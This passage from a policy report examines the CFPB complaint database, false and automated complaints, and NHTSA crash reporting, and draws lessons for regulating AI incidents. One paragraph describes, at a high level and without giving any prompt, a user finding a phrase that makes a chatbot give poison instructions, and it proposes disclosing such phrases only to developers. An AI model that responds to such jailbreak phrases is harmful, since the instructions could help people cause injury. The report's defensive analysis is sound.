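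Experian's relief rate fell sharply in 2025, while the CFPB was still publishing complaint narratives. This weakens the consumer groups' argument, made by Mike Litt of the advocacy group PIRG in National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, that companies fix problems because complaints are public. Public complaints may not worry a credit bureau much, because people cannot choose which bureau keeps a file on them.

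The stronger case for narratives is that outsiders use them to find problems. Jacobs quotes a borrower who called a tribal lender's terms "THE TEXTBOOK DEFINITION ON LOANSHARKING". A reporter could follow up on that accusation, which a category such as "payday loan" would not convey. Companies also learn from the text. Tal (2026) argues in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake* that the financial industry has lost a vital source of business intelligence.

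State attorneys general had worried about losing access to complaints for months before the August decision. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia sued over the CFPB's funding. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said her office and others "rely on the CFPB for consumer complaints" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). According to Kelley Drye's *22 State AGs Sue CFPB Acting Director*, the states said they used complaints to open investigations and support court cases, and some state agencies consulted them daily. In April 2026, 23 attorneys general opposed the agency's draft strategic plan (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Lackluster Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Strategic Plan*, 2026). They objected, among other things, to a proposal to remove "improper submissions" from the database without defining the term, according to FindKnowDo's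 *State AGs Say CFPB Strategic Plan Undermines Consumer Protection*.

These officials should still have access to the narratives after publication ends, since the CFPB says it will keep sharing complaints securely with state agencies. Journalists, academics and legal aid lawyers lose the most because they have no such access.

### What happened when mortgage complaints became public

The best test of the database's effects is a study of its 2013 expansion. In *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, Dou and Roh (2024) examined whether borrowers avoided banks once they could see the mortgage complaints against those banks. Comparing banks with many complaints to banks with few would not answer this question, because a bad bank might have been losing customers anyway.

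They therefore compared changes across both banks and counties. In their illustration, Wells Fargo had many complaints in two Illinois counties, McHenry and Kendall, while Bank of America had many only in McHenry. If publication matters, Bank of America should lose ground to Wells Fargo in McHenry compared with Kendall. This comparison controls for anything that affected a whole county, such as falling house prices, or a bank everywhere, such as a national scandal.

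The data covered 118 large banks and about 29 million mortgage applications from 2011 to 2015. Where a bank's complaint rate was one standard deviation higher, applications fell by 10.5% after publication (95% confidence interval about 7% to 14%). The gap did not exist in 2012 or 2013 and opened in 2014, which fits an effect of publication. Mortgage complaints had no detectable effect on the banks' small business lending, which makes a general local boycott a less likely explanation.

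The true effect could be much smaller than 10.5%. When Dou and Roh compared only banks of similar size, the estimate fell to roughly 4% for the same difference in complaints, which is still a noticeable loss of business.

Total applications in a county did not change measurably with the number of complaints there, so borrowers apparently switched banks. They switched more in counties where many lenders competed and where more adults had finished high school. White applicants also reacted more than minority applicants to severe complaints, at least in the groups of banks and counties where wrongdoing was most likely. Publication evidently helps most where people have alternatives and can find the information, which fits the credit bureaus' apparent indifference to it.

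The study also suggests that complaints can be a crude guide to a bank's quality even when they are unrepresentative. Banks with higher complaint rates faced more CFPB enforcement over mortgages in the next five years, but this is partly circular, because the agency uses complaints to decide whom to investigate. Customers of those banks were also less satisfied in a *Consumer Reports* survey, which is a better check. The survey covered only 46 of the banks, and complaint rates accounted for about 16% of the variation in their satisfaction scores.

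### Whether banks improved

Publication might lead banks to treat customers better. A fall in complaints at the worst banks would not prove this, because complaints tend to return to more normal levels after an unusually bad month anyway. Dou and Roh compared how quickly this happened before and after publication. Before publication, about 44% of a bank's excess complaints in one month carried over to the next, compared with about 37% afterwards. The improvement came from banks with above-median complaint rates.

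This is weaker evidence than the fall in applications. The study compares the same banks before and after publication, without a group of similar banks whose complaints stayed private, so other changes in 2013 may have contributed. Banks may also have feared the regulator's attention more than the loss of customers, and the study cannot readily separate these motives. It also cannot rule out that banks moved staff to mortgages from products whose complaints were still private.

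The loss of applications faded in 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh think this is consistent with banks having dealt with the causes of complaints, but borrowers may instead have lost interest. The change is also hard to interpret because the study still ranked banks by their complaints as of March 2013, and those figures were four years old by 2017.

Investors also seem to have noticed the release. Over five trading days, shares in the banks it covered fell about half a percentage point a day more than expected from overall market movements, and banks with more complaints did worse. But there was only one release date, and the banking crisis in Cyprus was in the news that week.

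There is less evidence about whether companies change their conduct after reading complaints about a competitor. The CFPB expected in 2015 that narratives would help companies learn from each other's complaints in this way, and Tal makes a similar case, but neither measured whether companies did. Dou and Roh repeat a CFPB official's account that some banks tied executives' bonuses to how well they answered complaints. This shows that these banks paid attention to their own complaints, and possibly to how they ranked.

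None of this tests the decision of August 2026. Borrowers were reacting to the company names and categories that the CFPB published in 2013, two years before the first narratives, and still publishes today. Dou and Roh chose not to study the narratives, partly because customers who agree to publication may differ from those who refuse. Their results support naming companies and suggest that borrowers can respond to complaints without reading the text.

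The text matters more to someone looking for a cause, as the trooper was. A regulator that wants both kinds of benefit has to publish the text and the counts.

### Decisions that come with publishing

Naming the company in published complaints is usually worthwhile, because people can't avoid a bank if they don't know which one the complaints are about. The exception is when the name would identify the person complaining. If an employee of a 12-person firm complains about an AI scheduling tool the firm uses, the regulator should name the tool but not the firm.

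A right of reply works best when the company can correct basic errors before anything is published. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products such as cots and toasters, runs a public database this way. It aims to send each report to the manufacturer within five business days and to publish it ten business days after that. The manufacturer can add a comment for publication or object that the report is materially inaccurate, for example because it names the wrong company. If the commission agrees, it can correct the report or leave it out. A manufacturer cannot block a report merely because it dislikes it.

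The CFPB waited up to 60 days for a company's public reply before publishing a consumer's narrative, so that both sides would appear together. It conceded that this might tempt companies to hold back their replies. Two months is tolerable for a disputed fee but too long for a product that may be hurting people, and the product commission's three weeks is a better model. When the danger is serious, a regulator should be able to publish a warning at once.

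Complaint totals should be published with a measure of exposure, such as the number of accounts. Suppose one bank has 3,000 complaints and 30 million accounts, and another has 600 complaints and two million accounts. The first has five times as many complaints, but it has 100 per million accounts while the second has 300. In 2015, companies and consumer groups broadly agreed that such figures would improve the CFPB's complaint database. The CFPB called the task complicated and left it to others. NerdWallet, a comparison website, divided complaints by loans issued. A regulator can do this better because it can require every company to count accounts in the same way.

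Removing personal details is harder than deleting names. The CFPB based its method on US rules for health records and used software followed by human checks. It removed account numbers, references to other people, and customers' age, sex and race. It shortened or dropped ZIP codes for areas with fewer than 20,000 people. Customers could withdraw consent later, but the agency could not recall copies that others had downloaded. The deletions also made discrimination harder to study, because researchers need some of the details that the agency removed.

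### Private conversations and dangerous prompts

The text of an AI complaint can reveal far more than a complaint about a bank fee. People talk to chatbots about illness, debt and divorce, sometimes for months, and the relevant passage may make little sense without the rest of the conversation. A few ordinary details can identify a person. In an area of 20,000 people, a detail that fits one person in 100 leaves 200 candidates. Two more unrelated details that each fit one in 20 would leave, on average, fewer than one. Conversations also contain facts about partners, children and colleagues, who have not agreed to publication.

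So a regulator should not publish whole conversations by default, even when the complainant consents. In most cases it could publish a short summary instead, such as "A parent gave a child's weight in pounds. The chatbot treated it as kilograms and recommended 2.2 times the correct dose." This contains nothing private, and another developer could test for the same mistake within minutes. The developer would not know what to test from a bare entry such as "medical advice, wrong dose."

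If each summary took ten minutes, one person could write perhaps 40 a day, so a channel with a million complaints a year would need about 100 people to write them. Software could draft the summaries, and staff could check every summary of a severe case and a sample of the others. The regulator should also keep the original text and correct a summary if the complainant says it is wrong.

Publishing some reports would help people cause harm. Suppose a user finds a phrase that makes a chatbot give working instructions for a poison. If the regulator published the phrase, others could use it until the developer fixed the model, and perhaps afterwards on competing systems. Delaying publication until the fix would help only partly, because the phrase may stop working on the developer's own servers but still work on older models that people have downloaded. The regulator should give the exact phrase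 to the developers who need to fix the problem and tell the public what kind of failure occurred, how serious it was and which versions were affected.

Publication in tiers would let the regulator treat these cases differently without keeping everything secret:

| Who gets it | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Product, version, developer, task, failure, severity, company's reply, usage figure and a short summary | Within about three weeks |
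| Approved researchers and journalists | Conversations without identifying details, on the regulator's computers | After staff have checked them |
| Developers and deployers whose systems may share the fault | The exact prompt or method, and a way to test for it | Within days |
| The regulator's investigators | Full logs, the complainant's identity and any medical or employment records | As soon as they are available |

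Researchers need their own tier of access because public data can mislead them. Haendler and Heimer discovered this when the CFPB's confidential records contradicted their earlier finding on refund requests. Researchers who work in a secure setting and promise not to identify anyone should get access, whether or not the regulator or the developer expects to like the results. Journalists should qualify on the same terms.

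Developers will be tempted to claim that an embarrassing report is dangerous to publish. Some AI laws already keep incident reports confidential, which makes such claims hard for outsiders to challenge. The regulator itself should decide whether to withhold a report, record the reason and set a date to reconsider. It should also include every withheld report in its public totals. If a developer had 400 severe incidents in a year and the regulator withheld the details of 390, the public should at least be able to see both numbers and ask why.

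## False, duplicate and strategic complaints

In June 2026 the CFPB said it could not rely on its complaint data to represent the market. It blamed a surge in complaints about credit reports. Some came from people whose reports were wrong, and some from firms paid to get accurately reported debts removed. The agency has never shown how many complaints came from each group, although its new restrictions affect both.

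### The growth in credit reporting complaints

The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 1,657,600 in 2023, and the total then roughly doubled in each of the next two years. Of the 6,635,400 complaints it received in 2025, 5,806,800 were about credit or consumer reporting, according to the CFPB's annual report. About 5.1 million of those named one of the three national credit bureaus.

These are counts of complaints, not people. Since 2017 the CFPB's form has let someone complain about up to four companies in one session, so a person disputing one debt can file against all three credit bureaus and the lender. The agency has also seen more complaints per session and more repeat filers.

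The volume of credit reporting complaints makes other problems harder to see. Companies reported paying $104.8 million in response to complaints in 2025, but only $2.1 million of it went to people with credit reporting complaints. People with complaints about checking and savings accounts received $59.7 million, though they filed only 104,227 complaints. A corrected credit report can be worth a great deal to a consumer even without a payment, but an official who ranked problems by volume alone would hardly notice the ones with bank accounts.

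### Why it pays to file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to investigate disputed items within 45 days at most and delete any they cannot verify. This protects people from debts they never owed, but a genuine unpaid debt may also disappear from a report because the lender answered late or lost its records.

National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes credit repair firms that use software to dispute every negative item on a client's credit report, hoping to overwhelm investigations and get accurate entries removed. Suppose a client has ten genuine unpaid debts and the firm disputes each one with three bureaus. If one dispute in 20 succeeds, the firm can expect one or two deletions, and the failed disputes cost it almost nothing.

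Filing a complaint through the CFPB adds a deadline and a government record, which attract both credit repair firms and people whose honest disputes a credit bureau has ignored.

### Volume alone does not show abuse

Credit reports contain so many mistakes that honest people could have filed all of these complaints. National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) cites a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five people had a verified error on a credit report. About one in 20, or more than 10 million people, had an error serious enough to get them denied credit or charged more for it. If everyone who complained about the credit bureaus in 2025 filed one complaint about each of the three, then 1.7 million people complained, equal to 17% of the number with serious errors.

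However, errors don't explain the growth well. Surveys in 2021 and 2024 found similar error rates, while credit reporting complaints rose more than 37-fold between 2019 and 2025. People must have become far more likely to file, or to have someone file for them. The CFPB lists credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools among the causes, but a person who learned about the complaint form from a video may still have a real error.

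The geography of the complaints also suggests that errors are not their only cause. Relative to population, people in Georgia filed about three times as many complaints about mortgages and credit cards in 2025 as people in Vermont, and 29 times as many about credit reporting. Georgians may have more debts in collection, and so more entries to dispute, but their credit reports are unlikely to contain 29 times as many mistakes. Organised filing, or advice that spreads locally, probably explains part of the gap.

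Joann Needleman, a lawyer who represents financial companies, told National Mortgage News that the number of duplicate, boilerplate complaints was "overwhelming". Companies returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates in 2025, roughly one for every 20 the CFPB sent them, and one bureau returned more than 60% of these. The CFPB leaves duplicates out of its totals once companies identify them, so these duplicates can't explain the growth in the published figures.

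The evidence of fraud is even harder to interpret because it depends heavily on who is checking for it. Consumer groups point out that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties, but that figure misses third-party firms that hide their involvement well. In 2025, one of the three credit bureaus accounted for more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud. It probably applied a looser test than the others, since many people complain to all three at once and it is unlikely to have received that much of the fraud.

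GAO tried to check the CFPB's account. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the CFPB did not answer routine questions about its data and referred the auditors to public information. GAO could not verify the concerns about abuse, though it found the data good enough to describe trends in the number of complaints. The CFPB's general counsel called the doubts about data quality "a non-existent issue", which is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement in June.

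### Complaints written with language models

Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints to the CFPB. They compared word frequencies in the complaints with those in human-written and model-generated text. This method can estimate the share of machine-assisted writing in a large collection, but it cannot show whether a language model helped write a particular complaint.

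Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin ran a commercial AI detector on more than a million individual complaints from 2015 to 2024. Use of language models rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and complaints written with them were more likely to win relief. People who use chatbots may differ from those who don't, but the researchers still found an effect after using a statistical method designed to remove such differences. Their experiments suggested that language models helped by presenting people's problems more clearly.

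That is a good reason not to treat machine-written text as a sign of fraud. Better-off customers already get more money back, partly because their complaints give companies more to act on, and a chatbot could help other customers write complaints like that. Detectors also make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of four million complaints that people wrote themselves, a regulator that rejected flagged complaints would turn away 40,000 honest ones.

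Language models make duplicate complaints harder to recognise. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that the CFPB has acknowledged that it is difficult to respond when people draft complaints with ChatGPT. A model can reword the same story many times, so a filter that compares wording will mostly catch people who copied a template by hand.

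### The 2026 restrictions

In January 2026 the credit bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, asked the CFPB for several changes to its complaint form. The agency made one of them on 4 February, adding three pages that tell people they must first dispute an error with the credit bureau and then wait 45 days, or the CFPB may stop processing their complaint. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that people must also attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the error.

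The pages, which carry a warning partly in capital letters, are about credit reports, but people complaining about mortgages or debt collectors also see them, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help*.

The CFPB had made further changes by June. It now requires people who create an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile number, and anyone filing for someone else to disclose that. The agency also plans to check addresses, which should catch some obvious errors. In 2025 it recorded 228 complaints from the US Minor Outlying Islands, where almost nobody lives, though some filers may have selected the wrong location from a menu.

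| Change | Status in 2026 | Honest people it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute with the bureau first, then wait 45 days | In force from February | People who could not file a dispute or cannot prove they did |
| Statement that the complaint is true | In force from February | People who are unsure of the details |
| Email and mobile check for online accounts | In force by June | People without their own phone |
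| Disclosure of third parties | In force by June | Few, if relatives and advisers can register easily |
| Address check | Planned | People who are homeless or have just moved |
| Limits per phone number or internet address | Requested by the bureaus | Families, and users of libraries and shelters |

The CFPB says the law requires the prior dispute. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress told the agency to take complaints and set no such condition. The Center appears to have the better argument, because the older credit reporting law specifies which complaints the agency must pass to the bureaus but does not tell it to refuse the rest.

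Asking people to raise the problem with the company first is reasonable, and about 90% of those complaining about errors or failed investigations say they had already filed a dispute. But the credit bureaus' records differ widely. The CFPB found that Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of these cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate had risen to match or exceed what consumers reported.

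Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* reports that the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the credit bureau indicates that there was no earlier dispute. If the CFPB applied this rule strictly, TransUnion could get about 70% of these complaints dropped, while Experian could get hardly any dropped, mainly because the two companies keep their records differently.

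The agency had already tried accepting such complaints only from people who could supply a dispute tracking number. It later dropped the rule as too stringent because people had lost their numbers or had been unable to file a dispute. In 2025 the public database contained 15,868 complaints about that difficulty. In 2024 another 691,100 complaints concerned improper use of a credit report, for which a dispute about accuracy would often make no sense.

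### Whether the restrictions reduced complaints

By GAO's count, the CFPB sent companies roughly 5.4 million complaints in 2025 and almost as many between January and September 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 450,000 to nearly 600,000. GAO's 2025 total is lower than the CFPB's, so the 2026 figure should be compared only with GAO's 2025 total.

The increase doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, since complaints might have doubled again without them. But the restrictions may have led some honest people to give up while automated filing grew, because credit repair firms can click through three warnings in seconds or have software do it.

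Consumer groups have given good reasons to expect deterrence but have not yet measured it. The National Consumer Law Center estimated that the new pages would take people an extra 300,000 hours a year, assuming a minute per page. That is only three minutes per person, and the greater risk is that a frightened person closes the page. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, also expects the login checks to deter legitimate complaints while doing little about frivolous ones. His opinion carries some weight because people often file complaints about debt collectors.

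Mortgage complaints would be a better test. Homeowners saw the same warnings, but credit repair firms have little reason to file complaints about mortgage servicing. If mortgage complaints fell after 4 February compared with their earlier trend, the most likely explanation would be that the warnings deterred honest people from complaining. The public database lists each complaint's date and product, so a researcher could check this without the CFPB's help.

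### A short seller's petition about Tesla

Someone with no defect to report can also profit from a false alarm. In January 2020 NHTSA announced that it was reviewing a petition to investigate about 500,000 Tesla cars for suddenly accelerating by themselves. The petition cited 127 complaints describing 110 crashes and 52 injuries. The petitioner, Brian Sparks, was short selling Tesla's stock, so he would profit if its price fell. Tesla called the petition false and pointed out his financial interest.

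ODI compared the complaints with data from the cars. Crash recorders store how far the driver pressed the accelerator and whether the brake was on in the last seconds before an impact. Tesla also had more detailed logs from many of the cars. In every crash for which ODI had such data, it concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. A faulty pedal sensor could create a false record, so ODI also looked for faults in the pedals, motor controls and brakes. It found none that had contributed to the crashes, and NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021.

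The drivers could have been wrong without lying, because someone who means to brake but hits the accelerator will sincerely remember braking. NHTSA also couldn't infer anything about the cars from Sparks's motive as a short seller, since a person who expects a company to fail may have found a real defect. The agency was right to check the allegation against evidence that neither Sparks nor the drivers controlled.

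However, Tesla supplied much of that evidence, and a company accused of a defect has an interest in the result too. An AI regulator in the same position should obtain the original logs and the software needed to read them, so that its own staff can repeat the analysis.

A short seller can profit on the day a regulator announces a review, even if the regulator later rejects the allegation. If a quick look at the logs could settle the matter, the regulator should check them before announcing a review. It should not wait long, though, because people may still be using a dangerous product.

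### Defences and their cost to honest reporters

Any defence against false reports will turn away some true ones. Suppose a channel for AI complaints receives 100,000 of them, 20,000 of which are false. An identity check that blocks 90% of the false complaints and deters 10% of honest people would remove 18,000 false complaints and lose 8,000 true ones. That loss might be acceptable for counting minor failures, but it would not be for deaths and serious injuries, where a single report should be enough to start an investigation.

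Identity checks also deter some groups more than others. The National Consumer Law Center cites figures showing that 22% of US households, and 46% of those with very low incomes, have no home broadband. Many of these people would file from a library, a shelter or a legal aid office, where dozens of people may share an internet address. In some families, several adults share one phone. A victim of identity theft may need to complain about dozens of accounts and would soon reach any limit on complaints per phone number. If the regulator required dates of birth or identity documents, someone could also steal them from it.

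Proof of use works better for AI than for many other products. A developer could attach a code to each conversation, which the user could copy into a complaint and the regulator could match to the log. This would expose invented conversations without revealing much about the person complaining. The code should never be compulsory, because a rejected job applicant or the target of a cloned voice has not used the system and has no code to give. The regulator should also inspect the log directly, since the credit bureaus' conflicting records on earlier disputes show the danger of letting a company decide which complaints are valid.

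Grouping near-identical complaints doesn't harm honest people if the regulator uses the groups only for counting. Five hundred complaints about one conversation should add one event to the monthly total, but 500 complaints that use the same template to describe different conversations should add 500. The software therefore has to compare dates, versions and conversation codes as well as wording. Staff should keep every copy, because one may contain a detail that the others lack.

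Random follow-up can show whether a sudden rise in complaints is real. Suppose complaints about a chatbot jump from 20 a month to 2,000. Staff pick 100 at random and look for the conversations in the developer's logs. If 90 show the failure the complainant described, the true share of all 2,000 is probably between about 82% and 95%, and the regulator should act. If only five do, the share is probably below 12%, and someone has organised a campaign or many people have misunderstood the product. Staff should not treat a complainant's failure to reply as proof of fraud, since most of the Fiat Chrysler customers ODI contacted about head restraints never replied.

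Penalties can deter organised fraud, but only if people understand they won't be punished for an honest mistake. The bureaus' trade group wanted the CFPB's notice to mention criminal prosecution, according to Money. A driver who is sure a Tesla accelerated by itself could read such a warning and decide not to report the crash. A regulator should say plainly that it penalises only people who knowingly file false reports. It should put most of its effort into firms that file false complaints for money, since they are easier to find and do far more damage than one angry customer.

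| Defence | What it stops | Cost to honest reporters | Sensible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One person posing as many | High for people without their own phone or who fear exposure | Routine complaints, with an alternative by phone or post |
| Proof of use | Invented conversations | Low if optional, very high if compulsory | Speeds up checking when a code exists |
| Grouping near-copies | Templates and repeated filing | None if it affects only the count | Every complaint |
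| Random follow-up | Campaigns that pass automatic checks | A message or call to a few people | Every sudden rise, and a regular sample |
| Penalty for knowing falsehood | Organised fraud | High if the warning is vague | Only with proof of intent |

A new channel should start by grouping duplicate complaints and following up on complaints at random, because these defences burden honest reporters least. It should add identity checks only if a sample shows that false complaints are common, and then measure how many people abandon the form at that step.

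A developer that can return complaints as suspicious can easily get rid of embarrassing ones, so the regulator should reopen a random sample of the complaints each company returns. The sample should be much larger when one company returns many times more complaints than its competitors.

### AI agents and competitors

AI agents can now fill in complaint forms for their users. The CFPB has warned that this lets bad actors flood its system with spurious complaints. Agents could also help many people who would otherwise never complain, such as someone with poor eyesight whose assistant notices that a chatbot has given two different doses for the same medicine.

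A ban on agents filing complaints would be hard to enforce and would mainly stop those that disclose that they are agents. A separate filing channel for agents would be better. Each agent would identify the company that runs it and the person it acts for, confirm that the person agreed to the complaint, and attach the relevant records. In return, it could file quickly and in a standard format. The regulator could then limit how many complaints each agent files without evidence, which is fairer than setting a limit for each internet connection and restricting everyone who shares one at a library.

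Agents that monitor a deployer's systems could report failures that no person had noticed. These reports could be very useful, but the regulator should count them separately from human complaints. Otherwise, when a large hospital group switched on such an agent, the chatbot the group used would appear more dangerous than its competitors.

Competitors have a reason to abuse the complaint system. A developer could pay people to complain about a rival, or have agents invent thousands of varied stories. Grouping complaints by wording would miss these, but few of the stories would match conversations in the rival's logs. A competitor could also use the rival's product 50,000 times, find 40 real failures and report only those. Every complaint would be true, but to judge how serious the failures were, the regulator would need to know about the 49,960 attempts that found nothing.

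The regulator should accept strategic complaints from an AI developer's rivals, because few people are better than a rival's engineers at finding faults in an AI system. It should require anyone with a financial interest to declare it and to state how many attempts they made. The regulator should then test the fault itself. If such a complainant reports 40 failures, the regulator should record them as one allegation with 40 examples, so that they don't trigger an alert meant for complaints from the public.

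## Crash reporting for automated driving

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires companies that make or run driving software to report certain crashes even if nobody complains. It has given regulators several years' experience with mandatory reporting of AI failures. Companies also send NHTSA early warning reports every quarter, but these cover a death or injury only after someone has made a claim or given notice. Under the order, a company must report each serious crash within days, even if it learned of the crash from a newspaper.

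### Which crashes count

NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software suppliers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA used an existing power to demand reports by order, so it did not have to write a new regulation. The list now has 106 companies. Companies that are not on the list have no duty to report, and neither do drivers.

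The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 systems can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 despite its name, because the driver has to supervise it.

A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the driver had grabbed the wheel one second before impact. The window also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. NHTSA kept the window at 30 seconds in 2026 because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is in control. Some of the reported crashes will be entirely the driver's fault, but investigators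 can identify those afterwards.

The order defines a crash broadly enough to cover a case where a robotaxi brakes suddenly and allegedly makes another car swerve into a wall. The time limit for reporting starts when a company receives an allegation, such as in a lawsuit or a customer's email, so the company cannot wait until it has confirmed what happened.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current criteria:

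| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
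| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

NHTSA's reporting criteria are broader for automated driving systems than for driver assistance because automated driving systems have no driver to correct them. The agency estimates that it will receive about 3,700 reports on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving systems in a typical year. There are fewer robotaxis than driver assistance cars on the road, so the broader criteria probably explain much of the difference.

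### What changed in June 2025

At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe a second version that allowed five days for less serious crashes. The third version took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed the rules further:

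| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Updates | At set intervals, even with nothing new | The next month, if there is new information |
| Driver assistance crash with a tow-away | Reportable | Reportable only if it meets another criterion |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Any injury or property damage | Property damage that meets the criteria above |
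| Crash involving several companies | Each one reports | One reports, unless others have different information |
| Month with no crashes | Empty report required | No report |

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice asking for approval to keep collecting the reports, NHTSA argues that it seldom found anything to act on in reports of minor collisions. It also says the kinds of reports it still requires have informed its investigations the most.

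Dropping duplicates is an easy improvement, since five reports of one crash take longer to read and can inflate the totals. The longer deadline does some harm, though usually not much. An investigator might lose a few days to inspect a vehicle or find a witness, but the company should still have its own data.

The new damage rule also exempts some crashes that an automated vehicle causes. Suppose a robotaxi stops for no reason and a van hits it from behind. If the passenger hurts her neck but does not go to hospital, and the damage comes to $800, the company no longer has to report the crash. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary, and it relies on complaints and news reports to learn of minor crashes.

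The empty reports were useful because a missing one would have alerted NHTSA that a company had stopped reporting. A signed quarterly statement would restore this check with little effort. If each statement took 15 minutes, 106 companies would together spend 106 hours a year on them.

### What NHTSA refused to add, and how long the order lasts

NHTSA received 14 comments on its plan to renew the order in 2026. Most supported renewal, but many asked for changes, and NHTSA made none of them. Auto Innovators wanted companies to have five business days to report crashes instead of five calendar days. Another commenter wanted to remove driver assistance from the order, and NHTSA replied that driver assistance reports had informed many investigations.

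Other commenters wanted the order to cover near misses, miles driven and independent checks of what companies report. NHTSA said that reporting near misses and mileage would add to companies' work and change the purpose of the order, which is to help the agency find defects. It can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation. NHTSA's argument is reasonable against requiring reports of every near miss, because a cautious robotaxi may brake hard many times a day, but it is weaker against requiring mileage, since a robotaxi company surely knows how far its vehicles have driven.

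NHTSA objected that independent verification would delay the reports. But it could accept each report immediately and compare a random sample with the vehicles' logs a month later. The agency does search police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report. These sources are much more likely to reveal a missing crash than a false description of a reported one.

The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the third version. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, however, the White House budget office must approve most federal demands for information, and nobody has to answer one without a valid approval. In March 2023, the budget office approved the crash reports for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a current approval (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), but by May it was asking to reinstate a previous one.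 This change suggests that the approval had lapsed, which could give a company that failed to report during the gap a defence against a penalty.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be harder to drop or weaken because the agency would have to consult the public before changing it. An AI regulator could likewise start with an order to named developers and write the permanent rule after a few years of reports.

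### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that holds the data, warns against using crash totals to judge which company is the most dangerous. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the counts have no measure of exposure.

Mileage alone would not solve the problem, because companies differ in how many of their own crashes they discover. Some cars send data to the manufacturer moments after an air bag fires. Others send nothing, so their makers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. These invented figures show what can happen:

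| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system engaged | 100 million | 50 million |
| Serious crashes | 50 | 50 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Crashes reported | 45 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Maker B's system crashes twice as often per mile, yet it looks better on both the raw count and the reported rate. Maker B also has a reason not to improve its data collection, because every extra crash it detects will make its system look worse.

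Even Tesla, which collects far more data than most carmakers, misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, in April 2024, it noted that Tesla received data mainly on crashes in which air bags or similar devices had deployed. Air bags deploy in about 18% of crashes reported to police. A car's air bags may not deploy when it hits a pedestrian, so Tesla might not learn of a crash that the order requires it to report.

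Drivers use some assistance systems mainly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer than in cities. A fair comparison would therefore need crash and mileage data from similar roads, and a type of crash that every company detects equally well. Fatal crashes come closest to this because police investigate them, but they are too rare for comparing small fleets.

Changes in a single company's count over time are also hard to interpret. Reports of some kinds of crash dropped in June 2025 because the reporting criteria changed. Some companies had classified driver assistance as automated driving, or vice versa, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

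Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the system's version, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes with a Tesla system engaged and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether a crash happened before or after a fix. An AI regulator should treat the version number as public, since a developer loses little by disclosing which release failed.

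### Two Tesla investigations

Two investigations of FSD show what crash reports and complaints each contribute. One concerns glare, fog and dust, and the other concerns red lights and traffic lanes.

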